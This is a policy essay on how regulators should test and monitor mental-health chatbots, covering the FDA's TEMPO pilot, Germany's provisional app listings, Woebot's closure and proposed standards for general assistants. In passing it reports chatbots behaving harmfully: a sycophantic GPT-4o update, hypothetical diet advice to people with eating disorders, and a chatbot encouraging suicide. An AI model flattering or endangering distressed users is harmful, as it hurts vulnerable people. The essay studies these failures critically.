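Giving the new version to 1% of users for a few days can reveal an obvious fault, such as a chatbot that starts recommending diets to people with eating disorders, but not a modest rise in a rare type of crisis. To detect such a rise, the company would have to keep half its users on the old version for about five weeks. By then the new version would have caused about 70 extra crises, more than if the company had released it to everyone and noticed the rise within two weeks.

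Randomly splitting users between the old and new versions can still be worth the wait. If everyone switches on the same day, a rise in harm might come from the update or from a celebrity's suicide, exam season or the start of winter, which would affect both halves of a random split equally. The company also has to run the comparison for long enough, since attachment can take weeks to build up, and measure a better outcome than whether people like the replies, which is what OpenAI measured for the GPT-4o update.

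### Conversations are not outcomes

The 120 events in the example are conversations, which the company can see. It can't count suicide attempts in the same way, because a person may close the app and attempt suicide an hour later. When someone stops using the app, the company can't tell from its logs whether they have died or lost interest.

A count of conversations flagged as crises can also mislead. If an update makes people more willing to confide in the chatbot, the software will flag more crises even if no more people are suicidal. If an update makes the chatbot colder and people stop telling it how they feel, the count will fall, which will look like an improvement. Retraining the filter that flags conversations can change the count too.

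Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes how Limbic, the company behind the Limbic Care app, monitored its products by analysing 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users in Britain and North America. A language model scored each conversation on a scale that experts use to rate human therapists, and clinicians scored 128 of them as a check. This is a practical way to notice a fall in the quality of the replies, but it doesn't show whether the users recovered.

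A company could try to learn that by sending users a questionnaire a month later, although the most unwell users may be the least likely to answer. It could also ask permission to check health records, as in the invented limited release described earlier. That is feasible for a clinic or an insurer, but the maker of a general assistant may have only a user's email address, and many people would be alarmed if it asked to see their hospital records.

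### TEMPO

The FDA is already testing earlier access in exchange for later evidence through its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, including the need for authorisation before sale, while it offers its device through ACCESS. ACCESS is a payment scheme in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and it ties providers' earnings to measurable improvements in patients' health.

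The FDA plans to accept about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk. The manufacturer proposes its own performance goals, statistical plan and timetable. It collects patient data, shares it with the FDA and reports harms at intervals such as every six months. It eventually applies for authorisation, which the agency doesn't promise to grant. The leniency covers only care under ACCESS, not sales to the general public.

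By 21 August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Dexcom's product helps people monitor their glucose, and Cadence's helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. SonderMind offers a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are already having therapy or taking medication. Limbic's Unpacked is a therapeutic chatbot that uses an AI voice to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, including landlines.

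Some Americans can therefore receive treatment from a therapeutic chatbot with the FDA's knowledge but without its authorisation. The agency states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* that the company submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies, before it entered the pilot. The FDA hasn't published which evidence it relied on. Innolitics considers the best public evidence to be a study in which 227 volunteers each had one session with either a human therapist, an ordinary language model or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which gave Limbic's version an average of 4.5 for competence and the ordinary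 model 3.2, and they rated Limbic's version above the human therapists.

As Innolitics acknowledges, the study rated single transcripts and didn't follow anyone to see if they got better. This matters because in the earlier trial of Limbic Care, a different product, people's symptoms improved no more than those of people given a workbook.

The safety arrangements are stronger. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. Its clinicians review sessions, receive alerts in real time and can take over. The clinicians will be needed, because the filter that looks for suicidal thoughts and risks to others scored 0.69 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A filter would get that score if it caught 69% of risky messages and 31% of its alarms were false. A patient in trouble will probably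 send more than one such message, which gives the filter several chances to catch one. But Brooke Trainum, who works on practice policy for a clinicians' association, told the FDA's advisers that people often ignore frequent alerts.

The pilot's main weakness is that the FDA's list of what makers should submit doesn't include a comparison group. In the Therabot trial, depression scores among people on the waiting list fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks. If Unpacked's patients improve by the same amount, Limbic may be paid for the improvement without having caused it.

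Medicare could fill part of this gap. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, will randomly assign some patients to a control group that can't join ACCESS for 12 months, according to its *Beneficiary Notices*. Medicare also pays for hospital care, so CMS could compare admissions in the two groups, which a chatbot company could not do on its own. However, the comparison is designed to test the payment scheme as a whole. Patients in ACCESS will use many providers and products, so a fault in one of them might not show in the average.

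Lawyers have criticised the pilot for vagueness. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* says the FDA hasn't defined how much evidence a maker needs to join, or where serious risk begins. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) finds little concrete detail about what companies gain. A blog post, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), reports the more serious complaint that companies largely choose their own safety limits, including which patients to exclude. However, according to McDermott's *ACCESS Explained*, the FDA has given no sign that it will excuse anyone from reporting adverse events, so a harm from Unpacked should enter the official reporting system, unlike the same harm from a wellbeing app.

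### Germany's provisional listings

Germany has made this trade on a larger scale since 2020. Its public insurers pay for provisionally listed health apps, normally for a year, while the maker finishes a comparative study. The federal medicines agency approves the study plan first.

By the end of 2025, 74 apps had entered the directory, and fewer than one in five had shown a benefit on entry, according to osna.fm's *Why Only One in Five Digital Health Tools Prove Their Worth*. Insurers' figures quoted by BVMed, an association of medical technology companies, show that 60 apps began with a provisional listing. Of these, 34 later became permanent, a fifth of them with restrictions, and 16 left the directory because their makers couldn't prove a benefit. About ten were still being tested. Roughly a third of the 50 apps that had reached a decision failed. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare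 Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, which analyzed listings up to February 2025, put that share at 26% of 38 apps.

The scheme does get trials done. *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the industry association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, cites an analysis in which every permanently listed app had been tested in a randomised trial. Patients also got the 34 successful apps sooner than if the makers had needed to finish their studies first.

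The drawback is that patients used 16 apps, and insurers paid for them, without proof that they helped. The insurers also object to the price, which makers set freely for the first year. Their annual report, GKV-Spitzenverband's *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V*, notes some progress in 2025, when a third of new apps went straight to a permanent listing for the first time. But the insurers still want the directory to accept only apps with proven benefit. GKV-Spitzenverband adds that insurers may never recover overpayments from makers that go bankrupt, and that these claims have reached nearly 20 million euros. BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and thinks that unclear or very high requirements may be part of the problem.

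For a chatbot, the German design has an advantage over TEMPO because an app loses its listing unless a comparative study shows a benefit. We learn less about safety from it. The 16 apps left the listing for lack of proven benefit, so we learn little about whether they had hurt anyone, and a study large enough to show a benefit would still miss rare harms. A maker that replaced its language model halfway through the year would also spoil its study.

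Germany has begun to collect usage data as well. According to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), makers must submit aggregated figures, which the medicines agency publishes once an app has at least 200 users in a quarter. They must also state how many minutes a week they recommend using the app and the longest time they intend people to keep using it. If chatbot makers had to do the same, outsiders could see whether people were using a chatbot far more than its maker recommended.

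### Should the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale?

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale if makers monitor them more closely afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments on the paper gave competing advice on how to regulate these devices. Speakers at the agency's November 2025 meeting had already made several of the main arguments.

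The case for accepting more uncertainty is strongest for rare harms. No affordable trial will find a harm that affects one user in 100,000, so a longer wait before release would add little protection against it. Waiting also has a drawback, since people who can't get a supervised chatbot may use an unsupervised one. Harper, whose company profits from the FDA's partnership with selected companies, argues that existing rules predate generative AI and presents the partnership as a responsible way to bring the technology into healthcare. Ordinary care can also reveal things that a trial can't, such as how a product works for people who would never volunteer for one.

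Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the advisers that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. He also feared that companies would use an authorisation to make it harder for injured people to sue. Innolitics expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely but is unsure how the agency will enforce it. Diana Zuckerman's point about understaffing applies here too.

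The history of drug approval supports the critics on the question of benefit. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence if the company promises a further trial. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on those terms in 2011. The later trial found no benefit, but its results came out only in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company that is selling its product has little reason to hurry a study that might end sales. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the further trial be under way before approval.

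According to Sidley, the advisers thought it essential to balance the requirements before and after sale, but they didn't say where the balance lies. A sensible division would depend on what each method can measure. A maker should show before release that its chatbot handles crises acceptably and doesn't cause common harms, and monitoring can then look for rare harms. If a regulator lets the maker postpone proof of benefit, the comparative study should already be recruiting participants, and the permission to sell should expire on a fixed date.

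### Outside testing, incident reports and rules for stopping

A company that monitors its own product decides what to count and what to publish, so several speakers at the FDA's meeting wanted outsiders to test live systems. Two speakers from MIT, who asked for technical access to chatbots, said their method uses simulated people and needs no patient data. That removes most of the privacy objection to this kind of access, but not to letting researchers read real conversations.

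Miguel Amador, of the company Complear Health, proposed shared testing centres and federated data networks. In a federated network, each clinic keeps its own records and researchers send their analysis to the clinics. Two speakers from the consultancy Healthsperien called for a national registry of people who use these tools. With a registry, researchers could count each product's users and track what happens to them over the years, which they can't do with spontaneous reports.

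Incident reports would be more useful for chatbots than for drugs if companies stated which version was running, what it wrote, what happened to the person and how many others had the same version. Device makers usually have 30 days to report an incident, which would be too long for a chatbot because it could have millions of conversations in that time. A company that can withdraw a version in a day can also warn the regulator within a few days.

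The company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a new version. In the example of 12 million users, it could restore the old version whenever it counts 142 or more crises in a week. It would then have about a three in four chance of catching a 25% rise in the first week, but it would also have one or two false alarms a year. If it waited for 155, it would have a false alarm about once in 15 years but would catch the rise in the first week only about a third of the time. With a drug, a false alarm can deprive patients of a useful treatment for years. Restoring last month's chatbot usually does much less harm, so the lower threshold makes more sense. For the worst failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, one confirmed case should be enough to suspend the version responsible.

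Withdrawing a chatbot can also do harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested at losing the old model that the company restored it for paying users within days. Suddenly withdrawing a therapy chatbot could leave some patients worse off, so its maker needs a plan for passing them to a human.

### Consent

A staged release is an experiment on the people who get the new version first. In a clinical trial, researchers must normally explain the risks, get each person's consent and have an ethics board review the plan. US rules impose these duties on federally funded research and on studies of drugs and devices. The rules usually don't cover a company that compares two versions of a general assistant.

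People can react badly to being experimented on without being asked. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that nearly 690,000 users saw, to find out whether the users' own posts would become happier or sadder. The effect was tiny, but when the study appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook hadn't asked the users for permission. It had relied on its general terms of use.

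A good argument for testing changes on a random half of users is that companies routinely change their chatbots for everyone without asking, and few people object on ethical grounds. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls it an illusion to think that a company behaves worse when it gives the change to only half its users and checks the results. If the company doesn't know which version is better, a random split causes no expected harm to either group, and the results may protect later users.

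That argument is weaker when the company has reason to suspect one version is worse, or when it tests something for its own benefit, such as a warmer persona that keeps people talking. It is also weaker for people in distress, who may not notice that the chatbot has changed or be well enough to stop using it. But if the company withholds every new version from people at risk until the general release, it won't learn how the version responds to them until all of them have it.

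TEMPO takes a middle course. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker may ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards. The FDA hasn't published whether it agreed to this for Limbic. But Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025) notes that providers must get enhanced consent from patients before using a device in the pilot. The Medicare agency suggests telling patients that the device is part of a pilot, that the FDA hasn't evaluated its effectiveness and that the FDA may receive their data. The suggested wording mentions no risks, and a patient can agree to it by accepting terms and conditions.

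Makers of other chatbots could do at least as much. They could ask people at sign-up, rather than during a crisis, whether they would be willing to receive new versions early and answer questions about their health a month later. People who refused would keep the older version for as long as it was available. The volunteers would differ from other users, as they do in any trial, but if only 1% of a company's 12 million users agreed, it would have 120,000 volunteers.

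## Should general-purpose chatbots have to pass the same test?

A general-purpose chatbot should have to respond to people in distress as safely as a therapeutic one does, but its maker should have to prove that it treats depression only if the maker says it does. Few of the organisations in this debate make that distinction, partly because they have mostly been answering a narrower question. Many of them spoke to the FDA's advisers at a meeting in November 2025. According to the FDA's summary, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. Several speakers discussed those tools anyway.

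### The case for one standard

People use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support even when companies don't market them for it. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, cites a survey in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used a language model for mental health purposes. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that this use complicates the concept of intended use, on which medical device law depends. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described the same problem to the FDA's advisers as a grey area, where companies market a product for one purpose and people use it for another.

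Even with clearer labels, a grey area would remain because people's needs change. Zuckerman (2025) points out in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* that ordinary trouble with coping or making friends overlaps with problems that can turn, sometimes unpredictably, into suicidal thoughts. Someone may start using a chatbot for the first kind of problem and months later be using it for the second. If the chatbot then gives dangerous advice, the harm is the same whether its maker called it a therapist or a writing assistant.

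A rule based on claims also rewards companies for not making them, as in the earlier example of one model sold as three apps. Sneha Dave, who runs the advocacy group Generation Patient, gave roughly this reason when she asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, since the companions often serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or helpful. New York City (2025) asked for clear guardrails on consumer products that provide "quasi-therapeutic services".

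However, a company shouldn't have to run trials only because people use its chatbot for emotional support. People also turn to novels, bartenders and search engines when they are grieving, and nobody asks a publisher to show that a novel relieves depression. A chatbot differs from a novel in that it responds to the individual, and from a bartender in that one fault can affect every user at once. These differences are good reasons to test how it responds when someone is in danger, but weaker reasons to demand proof of benefit, because a company that never promised to relieve depression hasn't misled anyone if its chatbot doesn't.

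### One product, many purposes

A drug trial needs a condition, a group of patients and an endpoint, and a general assistant has no obvious equivalent for any of these. Emotional support is a small part of what people use it for. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put such conversations at 2.9% of the total. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and outside economists, classed 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection.

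This would make a trial of the whole product very inefficient. Suppose one participant in ten would use the chatbot for support, and their PHQ-9 scores would improve by an extra two points. Averaged over all participants, the difference would be only 0.2 points. By the formula given earlier, detecting it would require about 14,100 people in each group instead of 141.

Researchers can test a general-purpose chatbot for a single use. They can recruit people who want emotional support and give them the chatbot for that, as the ChatMind trial did with ordinary ChatGPT. They can also use one safety endpoint for every use, since an assistant shouldn't help with a suicide, whatever the user opened it for. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes heavy rules, prefers testing specific tasks to testing general competence. In its comments to the FDA, it includes recognising when to escalate a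 case among the tasks worth testing (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). It was writing only about medical devices, but the same test can be run on a chatbot whether or not the law calls it a device.

### Delay, and where people would go instead

Trials would also delay a product that people use for many other things. The hypothetical wellbeing chatbot described earlier took 30 months to reach the public. If OpenAI had followed the same timetable with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, the model would have come out in November 2026. Such a wait could make users less safe, because newer models have done much better than GPT-4o on several tests of how they respond to people in crisis.

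This is a strong objection to requiring treatment trials for every new model. It is a weak objection to simulated tests, which developers can run in days for a few thousand dollars. Developers would have to fix a model that failed before releasing it, but they could keep the previous version in use meanwhile.

A second worry is that people would switch to something worse. Some models are free to download, and a company abroad may ignore an American rule. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health app Earkick, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) that millions of people are using these tools and "they're not going back". There is some evidence that people get around restrictions. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of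 Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians turned to tools to bypass the block, and that programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

In the Italian case, an entire service disappeared overnight. If the largest companies had to test for crises before each release, their chatbots would stay available, so most users would have no reason to leave. The objection applies much better to a rule that led companies to refuse emotional conversations altogether. People whom ChatGPT turned away might well look for a chatbot with no safeguards, though nobody has measured how many would.

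### Free speech

In the United States, a rule about what a chatbot may say could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A newer question is whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech.

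A legislature could reduce the risk by regulating how a product performs rather than the views it expresses. It could limit how often a chatbot may miss a suicidal crisis without favouring any viewpoint, but banning discussion of suicide would exclude a whole subject. Requiring permission before release is harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of restraints imposed on speech in advance. A duty to publish test results would probably be safer, but disclosure rules can also fail, as in *NIFLA*, which concerned notices that California had required clinics to display.

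### What waiting costs

Economists have argued about slow drug approval for half a century. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. New drugs also became rarer in Britain over the same period, so the law can't explain the whole fall. But Peltzman's side is right that officials have an incentive to be slow. They have to answer publicly when a bad drug injures people, but rarely when a good drug is held back, because the patients who needed it seldom learn that it existed.

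Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate how cautious a regulator should be by comparing the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which has few good treatments, they would have accepted a false-positive rate of about 25%, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they would have been stricter than usual. So the right degree of caution depends on how badly off patients are without the product.

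Therapists are scarce, so many people with depression go without treatment and are badly off. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, told the FDA's advisers that digital tools help most when people are receiving no other care. John Torous objected that many of the studies behind that finding compared the tools with waiting lists, and Pearson agreed that the concern was valid. Zuckerman argues that the shortage does not mean "that anything is better than nothing". Michael Abrams of Public Citizen asks why people with such serious diagnoses are refusing the standard treatment (Abrams, *Testimony to FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee*). His question is worth asking, but even with a better answer, training more therapists would take years.

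In a hypothetical case, a regulator must decide whether to allow a depression chatbot a year before its trial ends, and a million people would use it in that year. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that it works, in which case 100,000 people would recover who otherwise would not, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 5,000 serious crises. Early release would bring an expected 80,000 additional recoveries and 1,000 crises, so it is worthwhile only if one crisis counts for less than 80 recoveries.

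If nine in ten of those who would recover could have done so with a free general-purpose chatbot, the expected gain drops to 8,000 recoveries. Early release is then worthwhile only if a crisis counts for less than eight recoveries. The ChatMind trial was small, but it makes this second scenario plausible. Patients may lose little by waiting for evidence about one more therapeutic chatbot as long as ChatGPT is available. They would lose much more if ChatGPT were withheld too, even without counting its other uses.

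For real chatbots, researchers have not measured what share of users would otherwise have had no help, how often chatbots cause serious harm, or how many people a refusal would send to a riskier product, and they have only weak evidence about how long the benefits last. How many recoveries outweigh one crisis is a moral judgement that more trials can inform but not settle. Any confident claim that delay causes more deaths than early release, or the reverse, relies on guesses about several of these numbers.

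### Woebot

Critics of the present rules most often have Woebot in mind. The rule-based chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and raised $8 million the following year, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021 the FDA gave WB001, a version for postpartum depression, a "breakthrough" designation, which offers faster review. The consumer app remained available without a prescription.

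The company then began the kind of study that the FDA wanted. *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, the registry record on trials.co, describes a double-blind trial at eight sites in five states. It would compare WB001 with an educational app for eight weeks, while both groups also had their usual treatment. BioWorld called it the pivotal trial, meaning the one that would provide the main evidence for an application. The trial started in November 2022 and stopped the following May, after seven women had enrolled. The stated reason was "Internal company decision". Veeva, which republishes registry data, lists another double-blind trial that compared WB001 with an educational sham in 83 people.

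In April 2025 the company behind Woebot announced that it would retire the app on 30 June. HLTH reported this on 28 April, the day OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to validate products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

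That last detail is the best evidence in the story that the present rules can push a careful developer away from making, and testing, a medical claim. The company had run more trials than most of its competitors, yet it concluded that its next product should avoid the regulator. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people were using a general-purpose chatbot that had never faced the same demands.

The closure does not show that the FDA's standard was impossible to meet. Another company, Curio Digital Therapeutics, tested an eight-week program for the same condition, MamaLift Plus, in a randomised trial with a sham control. Of the 95 women using the program, 82 improved by at least four points on a depression scale, compared with 11 of the 46 using the sham. The clearance record, *K223515*, shows that the FDA cleared the program in April 2024 after a 517-day review, which is a long wait for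 a small company. Curio also had an easier case to prove, because MamaLift Plus is not a generative chatbot and women may use it only under a clinician's care.

It is also unclear whether regulation was the only reason for the closure. The consumer app had operated for eight years without authorisation before Darcy chose to close it. Authorisation might not have saved the business. Pear Therapeutics, whose addiction app was the first of its kind to be authorised, went bankrupt in April 2023 after failing to persuade enough insurers to pay. Woebot stopped its pivotal trial a month later. Bradley Karlin, of the federal research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to cover cleared prescription programs but don't yet cover standalone conversational ones. The record doesn't show whether insurance coverage affected Woebot's decision.

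The founder of another chatbot drew nearly the opposite lesson. Joe Braidwood launched the therapy platform Yara AI in 2024 and closed it the next year after deciding it was too dangerous (Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025)). Braidwood wrote that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025)). Neither founder's account is a measurement. Woebot's closure is evidence that the burden is unequal, and a government could equalise it by asking less of companies like Woebot or more of companies like OpenAI.

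### Where the advocates and companies differ

Public Citizen wants the strictest rules. Abrams calls for randomised trials with enough participants and a strong comparator, and would put standalone chatbots for depression in the highest-risk class by default. He thinks the FDA's job is to judge safety and effectiveness, not to "facilitate innovation". He also wants Congress to fund the reviewers directly, because he fears that device companies gain influence through the fees they pay. These demands concern chatbots that treat serious illness. Applying them to every assistant that someone might confide in would cause the delays described above.

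Zuckerman also wants randomised trials, and objects that many device studies have no control group. She comes closer than Abrams to asking for rules on general-purpose chatbots, warning that many people will be harmed if the FDA ignores "AI friends". But she says the agency lacks the staff to regulate all chatbots, before or after release. Both points may be right, in which case someone other than the FDA would have to run most of the tests.

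Slingshot AI wants wellness products to stay under the existing rules. The slides it showed FDA's advisers describe its app, Ash, as a consumer wellbeing product for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". Thomas Hull, a psychologist who is paid by the company and owns part of it, argued that current policies already deal with the main risks of such products. He said that Ash tells users repeatedly that it can't diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. But he also said that unmet need is driving people towards AI, and users who can't find a therapist can't combine the app with such care. Slingshot considers Ash low-risk, and could address this doubt by publishing how often the app misses a crisis.

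Nicholas Jacobson, of the Therabot team, shares some of the industry's objections but not its confidence. He opposes regulating chatbots disorder by disorder, and he warned the advisers against making them available only on prescription when so many people already use unregulated models. He wants purpose-built systems with expert-reviewed training data, crisis procedures and human oversight. The Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape* quotes him as saying the field should move with "much greater caution". A prescription route would be safer for the patients who used it, but it would not protect people who stayed with an ordinary assistant.

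The American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association both want more evidence. Wright, speaking for the psychologists, asked for stronger requirements before and after sale, and for a public list of authorised mental health tools so that people could tell them from products the FDA has chosen not to police. Brooke Trainum, speaking for the psychiatrists, said that no high-quality evidence shows that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That was a severe judgement, since Therabot's trial had already been published, though the trial was small and compared the chatbot with a waiting list.

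The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful products and discourage investment. It doesn't want the FDA to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it directly, and it insists that the rules exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It also fears that abrupt lines between categories would tempt companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. That criticism is perceptive, and it applies most strongly to the line the Chamber wants to keep, between devices and non-devices, because a company can move its product across that line by changing its advertising. The Chamber could reply that only Congress can change the line, since it is set by statute.

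In their own documents, AI companies accept some responsibility for distressed users. OpenAI has promised to hold back a model with serious behavioural faults and to test for emotional reliance, as described earlier. Yet in its usage policies of October 2025, it told people not to use its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) likewise says that Claude is not a substitute for professional care and should point people at risk towards human help. In these documents, each company decides what is safe enough to release.

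### Standards between a full trial and none

Legislators could ask for something short of a treatment trial, and the options below can be combined.

| Standard | What the maker must do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety without benefit | Rule out a set increase in harm | Applies whatever the maker claims | Useless products can pass |
| Crisis handling only | Reach a pass mark in simulated crises | Cheap enough to repeat for each update | Misses harms that build up slowly |
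| Tiers by claim | Show more evidence for bolder claims | Matches the proof to the promise | Rewards silence |
| Tiers by number of users | Show more evidence as use grows | Concentrates on the widest possible harm | Can miss small products for very ill people |
| Stricter rules for minors | Show evidence in young people or keep them out | Protects a group that trials have neglected | Needs age checks and may cut off help |
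| Liability | Pay for harm that the product causes | Delays nothing | Acts only after someone is hurt |

Between 1938 and 1962, American law required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. This was a poor rule for medicines, because people took useless ones in place of treatments that worked. It suits a general-purpose chatbot better, since most of the chatbot's benefit lies outside mental health. To test for harm, a company could randomly assign volunteers to its ordinary chatbot or to a version that answers emotional messages briefly and directs people to human help, with the same crisis support for both groups. If 0.5% of people would have an emergency visit anyway, ruling out an increase to 1% would take about 3,100 people in each group. OpenAI could recruit that many very quickly but a start-up could not, which is one reason to make the requirement depend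 on a company's size.

Requiring general-purpose chatbots to pass a test of crisis handling would be the smallest change from present law. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts twelve companion chatbot laws, in eleven states, that already require crisis referrals and disclosure that the user is talking to AI. A test would add a pass mark to these requirements. It should count needless referrals as well as missed crises, as both the FDA and the Chamber suggest for devices. It would still be a poor measure of dependence or of delusions that grow over months.

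**Tiers by claim** could work better with compulsory labels. Andy Molnar, who works on digital health policy, proposed to the FDA's advisers that labels describe a product's intended use, evidence and limitations, in more detail as the risk rises. A company that made no claim would then have to admit that it had no evidence, so it would benefit less from staying silent. But people in distress may ignore labels. Some states have chosen bans instead. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. These bans don't settle when a conversation with a general assistant becomes therapy.

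**Tiers by number of users** have a precedent in the European Union, which places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there. They make sense because the same rate of harm injures far more people in a widely used product. But the number of users shouldn't be the only test. A chatbot for people with psychosis could do a great deal of damage with 5,000 users, so its maker should face a high standard from the first day.

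**Stricter rules for minors** have the widest support. Abrams would keep children and adolescents away from autonomous therapy chatbots until trials show that the chatbots are safe and effective in adults, and perhaps afterwards too. Zuckerman wants a professional substantially involved in young people's use. Hardly any trials have included teenagers, so requiring evidence first would amount to a ban for several years, and some teenagers would lose the only support they had been willing to use. Such a rule would also require age checks, which adults may dislike and children may evade. The Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors in 2011 but upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas in 2025, so whether a chatbot rule was constitutional would depend heavily on how narrowly legislators wrote it.

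Developer **liability** has support from people who disagree about much else. Jacobson told the advisers that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Trainum, speaking for the psychiatrists, said much the same, according to RAPS. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have since lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organisation deploying a tool now usually carries the liability, and suggested that developers could indemnify it.

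The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful without delaying anyone's access. But a family must show that the chatbot caused the injury, which is difficult even with a full transcript, and small harms to many users may never reach a court. Liability may also conflict with strict approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Abrams fears that chatbot companies would use authorisation to block lawsuits too. Yet he proposes putting these chatbots in the highest-risk class, which would normally require premarket approval. Congress would therefore have to write the right to sue into the law if it wanted patients to have both protections.
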